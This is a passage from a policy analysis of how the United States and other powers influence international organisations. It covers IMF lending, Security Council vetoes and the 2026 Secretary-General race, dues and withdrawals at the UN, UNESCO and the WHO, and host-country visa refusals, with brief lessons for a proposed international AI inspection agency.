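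Researchers also disagree about why a UN vote should matter. Thacker chose votes that the United States had lobbied for, since these show who responds to American requests. Stone assumed that African countries' votes would reveal their sincere preferences because nobody cared much how they voted. If a government votes with the United States because it fears losing aid, as Copelovitch and Powers say happens in some cases, its vote may be good evidence of American power but is poor evidence of shared views. The General Assembly's agenda also changes every year, which can move a country's score even if its policies stay the same. Newer scales correct for this, but they don't measure how strongly a government feels or what it would risk for the United States.

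Loans might also change votes. Axel Dreher and Jan-Egbert Sturm studied 188 countries from 1970 to 2008 and found that large World Bank loans at near-market rates led countries to vote more often with the United States, while IMF loans did not. Studies that explain World Bank loans by UN votes therefore risk mistaking the effect for the cause, even when they use votes from earlier years. This problem looks smaller for the IMF. Buying votes with loans would also be a form of American influence, but it differs from rewarding countries for their existing loyalties. Studies of temporary members of the UN Security Council try to separate the two.

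Studies that measure closeness to the United States by foreign aid, the main alternative to UN votes, give conflicting results. In Stone's African data, US aid predicted quick forgiveness, but voting with the United States did not. For loan conditions, Dreher and Jensen found that votes mattered, while earlier work by Dreher had found no effect of US loans and grants. Dreher and Jensen suggest that aid is the poorer measure because Washington may turn to the IMF for allies it can't easily fund itself. That may be true, but if researchers can plausibly explain why either measure shows no effect, they can rather easily find favouritism with the other.

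Borrowers also choose whether to apply. If governments hostile to the United States avoided the IMF until they were desperate, they would arrive in worse condition and accept more demands, even if the staff treated everyone alike. Leaving out the countries that stayed away or refused the terms could create this kind of bias, although Dreher and Jensen argue that they have no selection problem because every country in their sample had an active programme.

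The hardest problem is separating US interests from those of its allies. Copelovitch stressed the role of the other large shareholders in a 2010 book on IMF lending. He and Powers have since reported that a borrower's average closeness to the five largest shareholders often explains its treatment as well as its closeness to the United States alone does. They conclude that American influence depends on the other large shareholders having similar interests. Thacker also acknowledges that the large industrial democracies tend to vote alike at the UN.

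### How many decisions are affected

None of these studies counts the decisions that American influence changed, so any estimate of their share is rough. Thacker's figures imply about four additional loans for every hundred countries that moved one standard deviation towards the United States in a given year. Ordinary differences in voting changed programmes by less than one condition out of 22. Debt ratings changed mainly where the formula's result was close to a threshold. The largest effects, in Africa, were on borrowers that had already broken the terms of their loans, and the very largest was on Egypt.

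Judging by these numbers, the United States appears to change a minority of decisions, mostly those where staff or directors have discretion. That is well short of capturing IMF lending as a whole, although the enforcement of loan terms may come close to capture for a few strategically important borrowers.

Stone's model also predicts small average effects, since a state that saves its influence for urgent cases will not affect most decisions. This makes the model hard to refute with the usual statistics, and a count of affected decisions can understate how much the influence matters. Dreher and Jensen cite the IMF's loans to Russia in 1992 and 1996, when the US government pressed hard for lending although Russia had missed its targets. In a dataset of loans, each of those counts the same as a small loan on which the US government had no view.

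## The UN Security Council: vetoes, appointments and payments for votes

Five members of the UN Security Council can each block a major decision alone, whereas only one member of the IMF can. The Council has 15 members and can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force in the name of the whole UN. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have permanent seats and vetoes, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. An AI agency built like the IAEA would refer its most serious cases to the Council, which held a meeting on AI in September 2026. The Council's history also shows how the strongest state fares when its rivals have the same formal power, and what it does to get the votes it still needs.

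### Nine votes and no veto

A decision passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. An abstention doesn't count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it through without endorsing it. Procedural decisions, such as whether to put a topic on the agenda, need only the nine votes, and no member can veto them.

By the Shapley-Shubik index, the permanent members hold nearly all the power. If the 15 members vote in favour one at a time in random order, an elected member tips the vote only if it is ninth and the eight before it are the five permanent members and three elected ones. Any earlier member would leave the total short of the nine votes required, and after the ninth vote only a missing permanent member could still tip the result.

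An elected member has a 1/15 chance of standing ninth among the 15 members. There are 3,003 ways to pick the eight members ahead of it from the other 14, and 84 of these include all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members. An elected member's value is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have about 0.019, and the five permanent members share the remaining 0.981, or about 0.196 each. By this measure, a permanent seat has about 105 times the power of an elected one.

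The Banzhaf index gives a permanent member 0.167 and an elected member 0.017, a ratio of only ten to one. Both indices give members with a veto far more power than members without one, but the ratios differ so much that neither is very reliable by itself.

The indices also give France exactly as much power as the United States. If the United States gets more out of the Council than France does, the reason must be something other than the voting rule. The indices leave out abstentions and who drafts the resolutions, for example. As at the IMF, they also do not show how little a veto helps to get anything passed. A permanent member can stop any resolution, but if the other 14 members were each as likely to vote yes as no, its support would decide whether a resolution passed only about 5% of the time. Any seven elected members can also defeat a resolution by withholding their votes, since that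 leaves at most eight of the nine votes it needs.

### The veto over the UN's chief official

The Secretary-General heads the UN's secretariat and, under the UN Charter, may not take instructions from any government. But the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and in practice the Council recommends only one candidate. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, so a Secretary-General who hopes for a second five-year term has to remain acceptable to all of them.

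In 1996 the United States used its veto to deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat in office since 1992, a second term as Secretary-General. The Clinton administration announced in June that it would oppose him, complaining that he had been too slow to reform the UN. He had also clashed with Washington over the war in Bosnia, and Republicans were attacking him in an election year. On 19 November the other 14 members of the Council voted for him and the United States voted against. He suspended his candidacy in early December, and within two weeks the Council chose Kofi Annan of Ghana, the head of UN peacekeeping, whom the United States favoured.

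The dominant state's influence is unusually easy to identify in this case. The United States had announced what it wanted and used its veto to block the alternative, and the other 14 votes show what the Council would have done otherwise. But the United States could not install any successor it liked. African governments expected the post to stay with their continent, and France opposed Annan in the early informal polls before giving way. Choosing Annan also did not give the United States control over him. In 2004 he called the American-led invasion of Iraq illegal, although by then he was in his second term and had no reappointment at stake.

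Permanent members also tend to get senior posts in the secretariat. For most of the past two decades an American has run the UN's political department, a French official its peacekeeping and a British one its humanitarian work. No rule reserves these jobs for them, but a candidate for Secretary-General needs the consent of all five governments and so is badly placed to refuse them. According to a CBS News report cited by Lippold (2026), Russia got the leadership of a new counter-terrorism office in 2017 in return for agreeing to the choice of Secretary-General. Lippold's article, *Have Our International Organizations Lost Their Minds?*, appeared in a small independent newsletter that is very critical of Russia's role at the UN.

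### The 2026 race

Secretary-General António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by early December the Council had not agreed on a successor. The Council tests candidates in straw polls, informal secret ballots in which each member marks each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The results are not official, but diplomats and campaigners leak them.

Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, has led nearly all the straw polls. Xinhua reports in *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) that she began on 30 July with ten votes in favour, one more than Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's UN ambassador. Rodrigues-Birkett overtook her in August by eight votes to seven, and Grynspan regained the lead in September with nine.

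In the first five polls, nobody outside the Council could tell whether a "discourage" vote came from a permanent or an elected member. At the sixth, on 16 October, the permanent members used red ballots. Grynspan, Rodrigues-Birkett and Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the IAEA, each had two permanent members against them, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026).

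Grynspan won 12 votes on 5 November but fell to ten on 20 November. Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) reported that by then at least two permanent members opposed each of the eight candidates. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, and Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, were no longer in the race, and Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had joined late.

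The table gives the leading results of the tenth poll, on 30 November. The two news agencies that covered it disagree about how many members opposed Rodrigues-Birkett.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those who discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebeca Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 |

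*Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives nine votes as the minimum for a candidate for UN secretary-general. Only Grynspan had that many, but two permanent members opposed her. Nusseibeh had cut the number of permanent members against her from three to one in ten days, but she was still one vote short, and a single veto would be enough to stop her.

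Without vetoes, Grynspan would probably have won months ago, since she reached nine votes in July, September, mid-October and all three November polls. This is uncertain because straw polls don't bind members, and some of her supporters may have expected someone else to block her.

The ballots don't show which permanent members are blocking whom, so this race can't show American control as the 1996 race did. US officials said in October that none of the candidates was ideal but did not rule them out, and the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, wanted a leader who would return the UN to peace and security. According to *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026), he called in November on candidates without enough support to "step aside". AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that a group of Republican lawmakers has urged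 the Trump administration to veto Grynspan over her alleged views on abortion. None of this establishes that either of the two red ballots against her was American.

Waltz said after the tenth poll that all 15 members wanted a decision this year but might have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats think one of the UN's under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker while the Council looks for new candidates. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, had expected a deal before Christmas but now finds a vacancy more credible each day. The UN has been without a leader only once, after Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in 1961.

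The General Assembly had already bypassed the Council in 1950. The Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, and the United States threatened to veto anybody else, so the Assembly extended Lie's term by three years without the Council's recommendation. The Soviet Union regarded this as illegal and refused to deal with him, and he resigned in 1952.

### An inspector who needs the permanent members' votes

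Grossi has stayed in charge of the IAEA while running for Secretary-General. His inspectors report on the nuclear activities of governments, including some whose consent he needs. The clearest conflict concerns Russia, because the IAEA monitors safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia has occupied since March 2022.

On 16 November 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that he planned to make Alexey Ferapontov, a deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, one of his deputies, in charge of the department of nuclear energy. Ukraine has had sanctions on Ferapontov since 2023 for his part in Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the plant. The regulator has since licensed three of the plant's six reactors as Russian. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, demanded that Grossi drop the appointment. He mentioned the campaign for the UN post and said there was no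 room for "political considerations or external influence" in the decision, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026).

Grossi replied that he was choosing a well-known expert: "I'm not appointing a country, I am not appointing a policy." He also pointed out that a Russian had held the post before. That Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, took the job in 2015, and the IAEA suspended him this September over a book he had published under a pseudonym (Digges, 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*). In October, Grossi had told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that staying independent was the essence of leading any international organisation, and that he already did so at the IAEA (Петров, 2026, *Гросси рассказал, как будет действовать в случае назначения генсеком ООН*).

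Some critics suspect a deal. Lippold found no evidence of one but criticizes the timing, because Grossi gave Russia a post it regards as its own while he needed Russia not to veto him. The timing is awkward, but a Russian might well have succeeded Chudakov anyway, and the same note to the board proposed an American for another deputy's post. The polls don't help settle whether there was a deal, because Russia may or may not have been among the permanent members against Grossi. Their number rose from two in October to three on 20 November, four days after his note, and stayed there.

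The conflict of interest exists even if Grossi has never acted on it. He said in June that a Secretary-General should solve problems and not behave like a "secular pope" or a judge, according to the Egyptian outlet فيتو's *مدير الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية يعتزم الترشح لمنصب الأمين العام للأمم المتحدة* (2026). Such restraint is a respectable approach to diplomacy, and an inspector who publicly condemned Russia might lose access to the plant. But a candidate would also choose restraint to avoid offending a permanent member, and an outsider can't tell which motive is at work. An AI agency could reduce the problem by requiring its director to resign before seeking another international post. A single fixed term would also help, because the director would face the same temptation if the major powers decided on reappointment.

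### What an elected member's vote is worth

An elected seat has almost no voting power by the Shapley-Shubik index, yet governments campaign for years to win one, and the United States appears to spend money on the countries that hold them. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, and a resolution that passes by a wide margin carries more authority than one that barely passes. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States then cut its aid to Yemen.

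In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) tested whether such cases were typical by comparing the aid countries received during their terms on the Council with the aid they received at other times. During a term, aid from UN agencies rose by 8% and American aid by 59%, which meant about $16 million more a year from the United States for a typical developing country. The American increase was about $45 million in years of important diplomatic events, which they identified by how often the New York Times mentioned the Council. Aid rose around the time a country was elected to the Council and fell back once it left. Most of the increase in UN aid seems to have come through UNICEF, the children's agency, which has always had an American head.

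The economists Axel Dreher and Jan-Egbert Sturm and the political scientist James Vreeland looked for the same pattern at the World Bank and the IMF. Their 2009 study of 157 countries between 1970 and 2004 found that the World Bank started more projects in countries on the Council, though its loans to them were no larger. Another of their studies that year found that elected members were more likely to be in an IMF programme. The three later examined up to 314 IMF loans made between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members' programmes had about 30% fewer conditions. This is much larger than the difference associated with ordinary variation in UN voting, which was less than one condition in 22.

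Because Council seats rotate, these results are more convincing than those based on General Assembly votes, where a change of government or policy could explain both the votes and the loans. Elected members' terms begin and end on fixed dates, and they can't stand for immediate re-election. Ghana's economy and its opinion of the United States don't change much on the day it takes its seat, but the value of its vote does. If aid rises then and falls two years later, general friendship between the two countries can't easily explain it.

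Elections to the Council are not random, however. Dreher, Vreeland and two co-authors studied 180 elections held between 1970 and 2005 and found that populous countries and the richer developing countries won more often, while countries at war won less often. A government stable enough to win might also be a good borrower. Comparing a country with itself in other years reduces this problem, and the same study found that aid did not predict who was elected. Many African seats also rotate within the region, so outsiders can do little to influence the timing.

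None of this proves that the money changed any votes. The United States might be rewarding members for votes they would have cast anyway, or paying to keep them friendly in case of a crisis. A seat also gives a small country's diplomats regular contact with powerful governments, so they may have more chances to ask for help. Voting records are hard to use as a test because members negotiate a text until most of them can accept it, and for long periods since the Cold War the Council has adopted most of its resolutions unanimously. Payments that led to softer wording or an earlier agreement would not show up in the vote count.

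The best-known attempt to win over elected members failed. In early 2003 the United States and Britain wanted a resolution to support an invasion of Iraq, and they lobbied six undecided members hard: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. Chile was waiting for a trade agreement with the United States, and Mexico sent most of its exports there. The sponsors never secured the nine votes they needed, and France had threatened a veto in any case. They withdrew the draft and invaded without the Council's approval.

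### Several vetoes at once

American influence is therefore more limited in the Council than in bodies where no rival has a veto. Aid may win the votes of elected members, but it can't override a Russian, Chinese or French veto. Vetoes also limit American influence over the choice of Secretary-General. In 1981 China blocked Kurt Waldheim, who wanted a third term, through 16 rounds of voting, while the United States blocked his main rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. The Council finally chose Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru, whom no permanent member opposed. Rival vetoes tend to favour candidates to whom none of the five permanent members strongly objects. This protects the UN from control by one state, but may also exclude anyone likely to stand up to the five.

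The drawback is frequent deadlock, which some members can tolerate more easily than others. The Trump administration has cut its funding for the UN and pulled out of many of its agencies, and Waltz speaks approvingly of having put the UN "on a diet". A government with that outlook loses less from a vacancy than one that depends on the UN, so it can hold out longer for a candidate it likes.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the Council makes no decision. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which had been reporting on North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. Because the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, Russia's vote alone was enough to close it. If the mandate had been permanent, Russia would have needed a Council resolution to abolish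 the panel, and any other permanent member could have vetoed it. The United States and ten other countries later set up a monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate and neither Russia nor China belongs to it.

If the United States and China each had a veto in an AI agency, neither could use the inspectors against the other. Each could also block adverse findings against its own companies, and American and Chinese companies build most of the systems the agency would check. A permanent mandate would keep a single veto from closing the inspectorate, but a veto could still block any inspection that needed a vote.

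## US dues to the UN, UNESCO and the WHO

The UN General Assembly decides the UN's budget, and no member has a veto there. The United States has one of the 193 votes but must pay more than a fifth of the budget, so its strongest influence over much of the UN is financial. It can withhold its dues, attach instructions to its voluntary contributions, or leave. It has used these methods on the UN, on UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and on the World Health Organization (WHO), with very uneven results.

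### How the UN sets dues

Assessed contributions are dues that members are legally required to pay. The Assembly sets each member's percentage every three years. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, the formula starts from a country's share of world income, averaged over three and six years, then lowers the share of countries with heavy debts or low incomes. A country whose income per head is 50% below the world average has its share cut by 80% of that shortfall, or 40%, and richer members make up the difference. Every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%, and no member pays more than 22%, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The ceiling helps only the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output.

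Peacekeeping has its own budget. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 19% more than their regular rate towards it, to cover discounts for poorer countries. The United Nations gives these rates:

| Member | Regular budget, 2025–2027 | Peacekeeping, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 22.00% | 26.16% |
| China | 20.00% | 23.79% |
| Britain | 3.99% | 4.75% |
| France | 3.86% | 4.59% |
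| Russia | 2.09% | 2.49% |

China paid only about 1% of the UN's regular budget in 2000, but it could now hurt the UN almost as badly as the United States could by not paying. It often pays late. In spring 2026 it owed $429 million to the regular budget and $870 million for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). Nobody has shown that China was delaying payment to extract concessions.

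### Money for chosen purposes

An earmarked contribution is a voluntary payment for a purpose the donor chooses. If an agency's members vote to split $100 million in dues equally between polio and heart disease, and one government then adds $100 million for polio alone, polio's share of spending rises from 50% to 75% without another vote. The United States gave the UN system $14.27 billion in 2024, about three times as much as Germany, the next largest donor, and most of it was voluntary.

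In a 2008 article in the Lancet, the public health researcher David Stuckler and his colleagues compared the WHO's budgets since the mid-1990s with the harm different diseases cause. In 2006–07 the WHO allocated 87% of its money to infectious diseases, 12% to non-communicable ones such as cancer and heart disease, and less than 1% to injuries and violence, even though non-communicable diseases caused most of the world's deaths. The imbalance was worse in the voluntary contributions than in the dues.

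That suggests, but doesn't prove, that donors were shifting the WHO's priorities. Vaccines and tuberculosis drugs may save more lives per dollar. Donors might also have given nothing if they couldn't choose the purpose, and then heart disease would have received no more money than it did. The study covers donors in general, so it can't show what the United States achieved.

Earmarking also has drawbacks for the donor. In a 2023 article, Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. They found that earmarked money made projects less cost-effective and less successful, which they attributed to the extra reporting that donors require.

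An organisation can also turn the money down, though few officials would find that easy. The UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, said in April 2026 that he would refuse American funds if recipients had to follow discriminatory US policies, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026). He said this knowing the money could save millions of lives. The United States had pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian relief in 2026, as Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* reports, while it owed the UN's regular budget roughly the same amount.

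### The bargain over dues in the 1990s

Congress learned in the 1980s that withholding dues could win concessions from the UN. In 1985 it passed a law to cut the US contribution to 20% of the UN's budget unless the largest contributors got more say over spending. The General Assembly responded by adopting a budget process based on consensus. The United States still had only one vote, but it had gained something close to a veto over the budget, as had every other member.

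By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion, by the UN's count. The UN borrowed from its peacekeeping accounts to cover daily expenses, so countries that had sent troops waited longer for reimbursement. Secretary-General Kofi Annan abolished about 1,000 posts, many of them already vacant. The United States was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly, which happens under the UN Charter once a member's debt reaches two years' dues. Its seat and veto in the Security Council were never at risk. In 1996 the other members had also voted the American candidate off the committee that reviews the UN's budget.

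In 1999 Congress passed the Helms-Biden agreement, which offered $926 million in stages in return for reforms and lower American dues. In December 2000 the UN General Assembly cut the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. It also reduced the American share of peacekeeping costs, though by less than Congress had asked. Congress accepted this and released most of the money in autumn 2001. Other members' dues rose to make up the difference, which the American media owner Ted Turner covered in the first year by giving $34 million.

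This is the clearest success for withholding. Three percentage points of the 2026 budget are worth about $100 million a year to the United States. But Congress offered a large payment in return, and it was asking for something the Assembly could grant in one decision, with the cost spread over many countries. The deal also mostly changed what the United States paid, so it is weaker evidence that money can change an organisation's findings or its treatment of particular countries.

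The deal did not end the debts. Congress has capped US payments at 25% of the UN peacekeeping budget since 1994, but the UN charges the United States just over 26%, so arrears build up even when the United States pays everything Congress allows, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

### UNESCO keeps its new member

In October 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions, and the Obama administration stopped paying the same day, PBS reported. It had to, because two US laws from the 1990s prohibit funding for any UN body that admits the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), or that gives full membership to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of a state.

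UNESCO lost about $80 million a year, or 22% of its regular budget. It cut its budget for 2012 and 2013 from $653 million to $465 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. An emergency donation fund had raised $75.1 million by late 2013, well short of the $188 million cut. That November the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference because it had not paid its dues. Some American experts worried that the cuts were hurting programmes the United States valued, such as tsunami warnings and Holocaust education.

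UNESCO did not reverse the admission. Eckhard, Patz and Schmidt traced what happened there from 2011 to 2013 and found that the staff and the member states both began major reforms, but little came of them because the two groups failed to act together.

The pressure probably failed partly because the cut-off was automatic. President Obama wanted to keep paying and asked Congress for a waiver, but never got one, so American diplomats could not offer to restore the money in exchange for a smaller concession. UNESCO could get its US funding back only by expelling a member that 107 states had just voted to admit.

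The same threat had worked in 1989 without being carried out. When the PLO applied to join the WHO, the US Secretary of State, James Baker, warned that he would recommend ending contributions to any organisation that upgraded the PLO's status. The WHO's members then postponed the application. The cut-off at UNESCO may also have discouraged other agencies from admitting Palestine after 2011. If so, the laws served the United States better than the UNESCO vote suggests, but it is hard to know how many applications they prevented.

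The first Trump administration took the United States out of UNESCO at the end of 2018. In 2021, while the country was out, UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Biden administration decided to rejoin and pay more than $600 million in back dues. US officials said they were worried that China was filling the gap left by the United States, notably on standards for AI and technology education, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. plans to rejoin UNESCO and pay $600 million in back dues* (2023). The United States is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

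### The cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). On 30 December the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, a cut of 9% according to Hendra's *Cut to the Quick* (2026) or 15% according to the Congressional Research Service. The UN also began abolishing about 2,900 posts. A month later Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

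One of the UN's rules made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even if the money was unspent only because members had never paid it. Countries in arrears got the credits too. In June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have had to give back $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

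In April the United States circulated its terms for releasing more money. Reuters' *US conditions for paying U.N. dues include China curbs* (2026), citing Devex, lists an overhaul of UN pensions, fewer senior posts, less business-class travel and a 10% reduction in long-running peacekeeping missions. The United States also wanted to stop China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. A UN spokesperson replied that dues were a treaty obligation.

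It is hard to tell what the pressure achieved. In July the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget 10% smaller than the last, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The cut resembles what the US demanded, but the UN had so little cash that it might have had to cut anyway. Congress had also told the State Department to sign agreements giving American auditors access to the accounts of each organisation it funds, but by June no UN body had signed one.

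The cuts also helped China and Russia. Both governments have long tried to reduce the UN's spending on human rights, and diplomats say the two countries' experts on its budget committee essentially follow instructions from home, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). In December 2025 more than 40 countries complained that the planned cuts fell disproportionately on human rights work.

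In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesperson said this removed the risk that it would lose its General Assembly vote in 2027, according to InfoQuest's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026). The United States still owed $4.26 billion at the end of the month. If it paid to keep its vote, the rule suspending votes over arrears gave the UN some leverage, but only enough to make a large member pay the minimum. An AI agency could set a stricter rule, for example by suspending a member's vote after one missed year. It would also need a reserve large enough to keep its inspectors working while dues were unpaid.

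### Leaving

President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and the government declared the exit complete a year later. It blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and lacking independence from its member states' political influence, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. It left without paying about $260 million it owed, and the WHO has no way to collect the money.

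Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* reports that the United States gave the WHO $1.284 billion in 2022 and 2023. It had been due to give $750.9 million in 2024 and 2025, about two-thirds of it voluntary. The WHO's members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and agreed to raise their dues by 20%. In November 2025 the WHO expected to lose more than 2,000 posts, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by mid-2026.

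The United States got little in return. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a pandemic agreement that the United States had already rejected. It stopped paying and withdrew its staff during its year of notice, so the other members had little reason to think that concessions to keep it in would bring the money back. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, instead told its board that he wanted an organisation that was "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*.

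On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). They include the UN's climate convention, UN Women and the trade and development body that Rebeca Grynspan heads. The order told agencies to leave as soon as possible and made no offer to stay in return for reforms, so it was not an ultimatum. It could still make US threats elsewhere more believable, because organisations still on good terms with Washington have now seen the United States leave others.

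When a country leaves an agency, a rival can gain influence there without replacing the lost funding. In May 2025, China pledged the WHO $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, less than a sixth of what the United States gave annually in 2022 and 2023, but China still has a vote on how the WHO spends its budget and the United States does not. The Trump administration seems to recognise this risk for technical standards. It has stayed in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where American and Chinese officials compete over standards for communications technology.

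## Host countries: the UN in New York and the African Union in Addis Ababa

A government that hosts an international organisation has some influence over it even if it pays nothing towards the budget. Delegates and foreign staff need its visas, and its telephone companies usually run the cables. The United States has hosted the UN in New York since the 1940s, and has used this to refuse entry to people it opposed and to eavesdrop on delegates and staff. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, is based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Suspicion of spying there has fallen mainly on China, which built the headquarters.

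### What a headquarters agreement grants

A headquarters agreement is a treaty in which the host gives up some control over part of its territory so that an organisation can work there. The UN and the United States signed theirs in June 1947. It makes the UN's premises inviolable, so American police and other officials may enter on duty only with the Secretary-General's consent. In turn, the UN must not let the premises become a refuge for people avoiding arrest.

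The United States also agreed not to obstruct travel to the headquarters by member states' representatives, UN officials, accredited journalists and anyone else the UN invites on official business. This duty applies regardless of Washington's relations with the visitor's government. If visitors need visas, the United States must issue them free of charge and as promptly as possible.

If the UN and the United States can't settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators decide it. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. Either side can also ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court.

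Congress approved the agreement that August but attached a reservation. Under it, nothing in the agreement could weaken the country's right "to safeguard its own security", or its complete control over the entry of foreigners into any part of the United States other than the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity. American governments have relied on the reservation to refuse visas. UN lawyers reply that Congress's own reports recognised two ways of protecting security, through visas valid only for the headquarters and its surroundings and through an agreed procedure for deporting people who abuse their stay. The UN's reading seems to fit the text better, because Congress exempted the headquarters district from its claim to control entry. No arbitrators have ruled on the dispute.

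### Refusing visas

Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the PLO, addressed the General Assembly in New York in 1974. When he applied for a visa to return in November 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz refused it, saying that Arafat condoned and supported terrorism. The UN's legal counsel concluded that the United States was obliged to admit him. The Assembly then moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. He renounced terrorism at a press conference the next day, and the United States opened talks with the PLO within hours. The Assembly acknowledged the Palestinian declaration of statehood before leaving Geneva, so the refusal seems to have gained the United States little.

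In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would deny or revoke the visas of Palestinian officials. The decision affected the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 others, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN allows Palestinian president to again speak via video*. The UN General Assembly let Abbas send a recorded speech. A year later the United States refused him again, and the Assembly extended the arrangement to other senior Palestinian officials and to UN meetings for the following year.

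| Year | Refused a visa | Assembly vote (for, against, abstaining) | What the Assembly did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | Yasser Arafat | 154, 2, 1 | Moved the debate to Geneva |
| 2025 | Mahmoud Abbas and other officials | 145, 5, 6 | Played a recorded speech |
| 2026 | Mahmoud Abbas and other officials | 152, 3, 4 | Allowed video for a year |

The United States has broadened its reasons for refusing visas. Shultz cited terrorism. In 2025 the US delegate also objected to Palestinian appeals to international courts and to the campaign for recognition of a Palestinian state, according to the United Nations (2025). These objections concern diplomacy and have little to do with whether an 89-year-old president would be a security risk in New York, but the United States maintains that it may refuse visas for reasons of foreign policy as well as security.

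Palestinian diplomats already accredited to the UN could still attend despite the refusals, the Associated Press reported in 2026. The refusals also did not stop Britain, Canada, Australia and France from recognising a Palestinian state in the days around the 2025 session, a step Washington disliked. But a recorded speech is a poor substitute for attending, because a president who isn't there can't take another leader aside. Russia's delegate voted for the video arrangement but insisted that it set no precedent for remote or hybrid meetings.

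Governments take their complaints about such refusals to the UN's Committee on Relations with the Host Country, which the Assembly set up in 1971. The committee has 19 members, including the United States, and can only report and recommend. In its *Letter dated 27 October 2025*, Iran's UN mission (2025) told the committee that nearly half of the Iranian delegation had not received visas for that year's meeting of world leaders. Iran's president and foreign minister got theirs very late, and the delegation had to stay within a radius of less than half a mile. In its *Letter dated 28 June 2024*, Russia's UN mission (2024) protested over a visa that the United States failed to issue in time.

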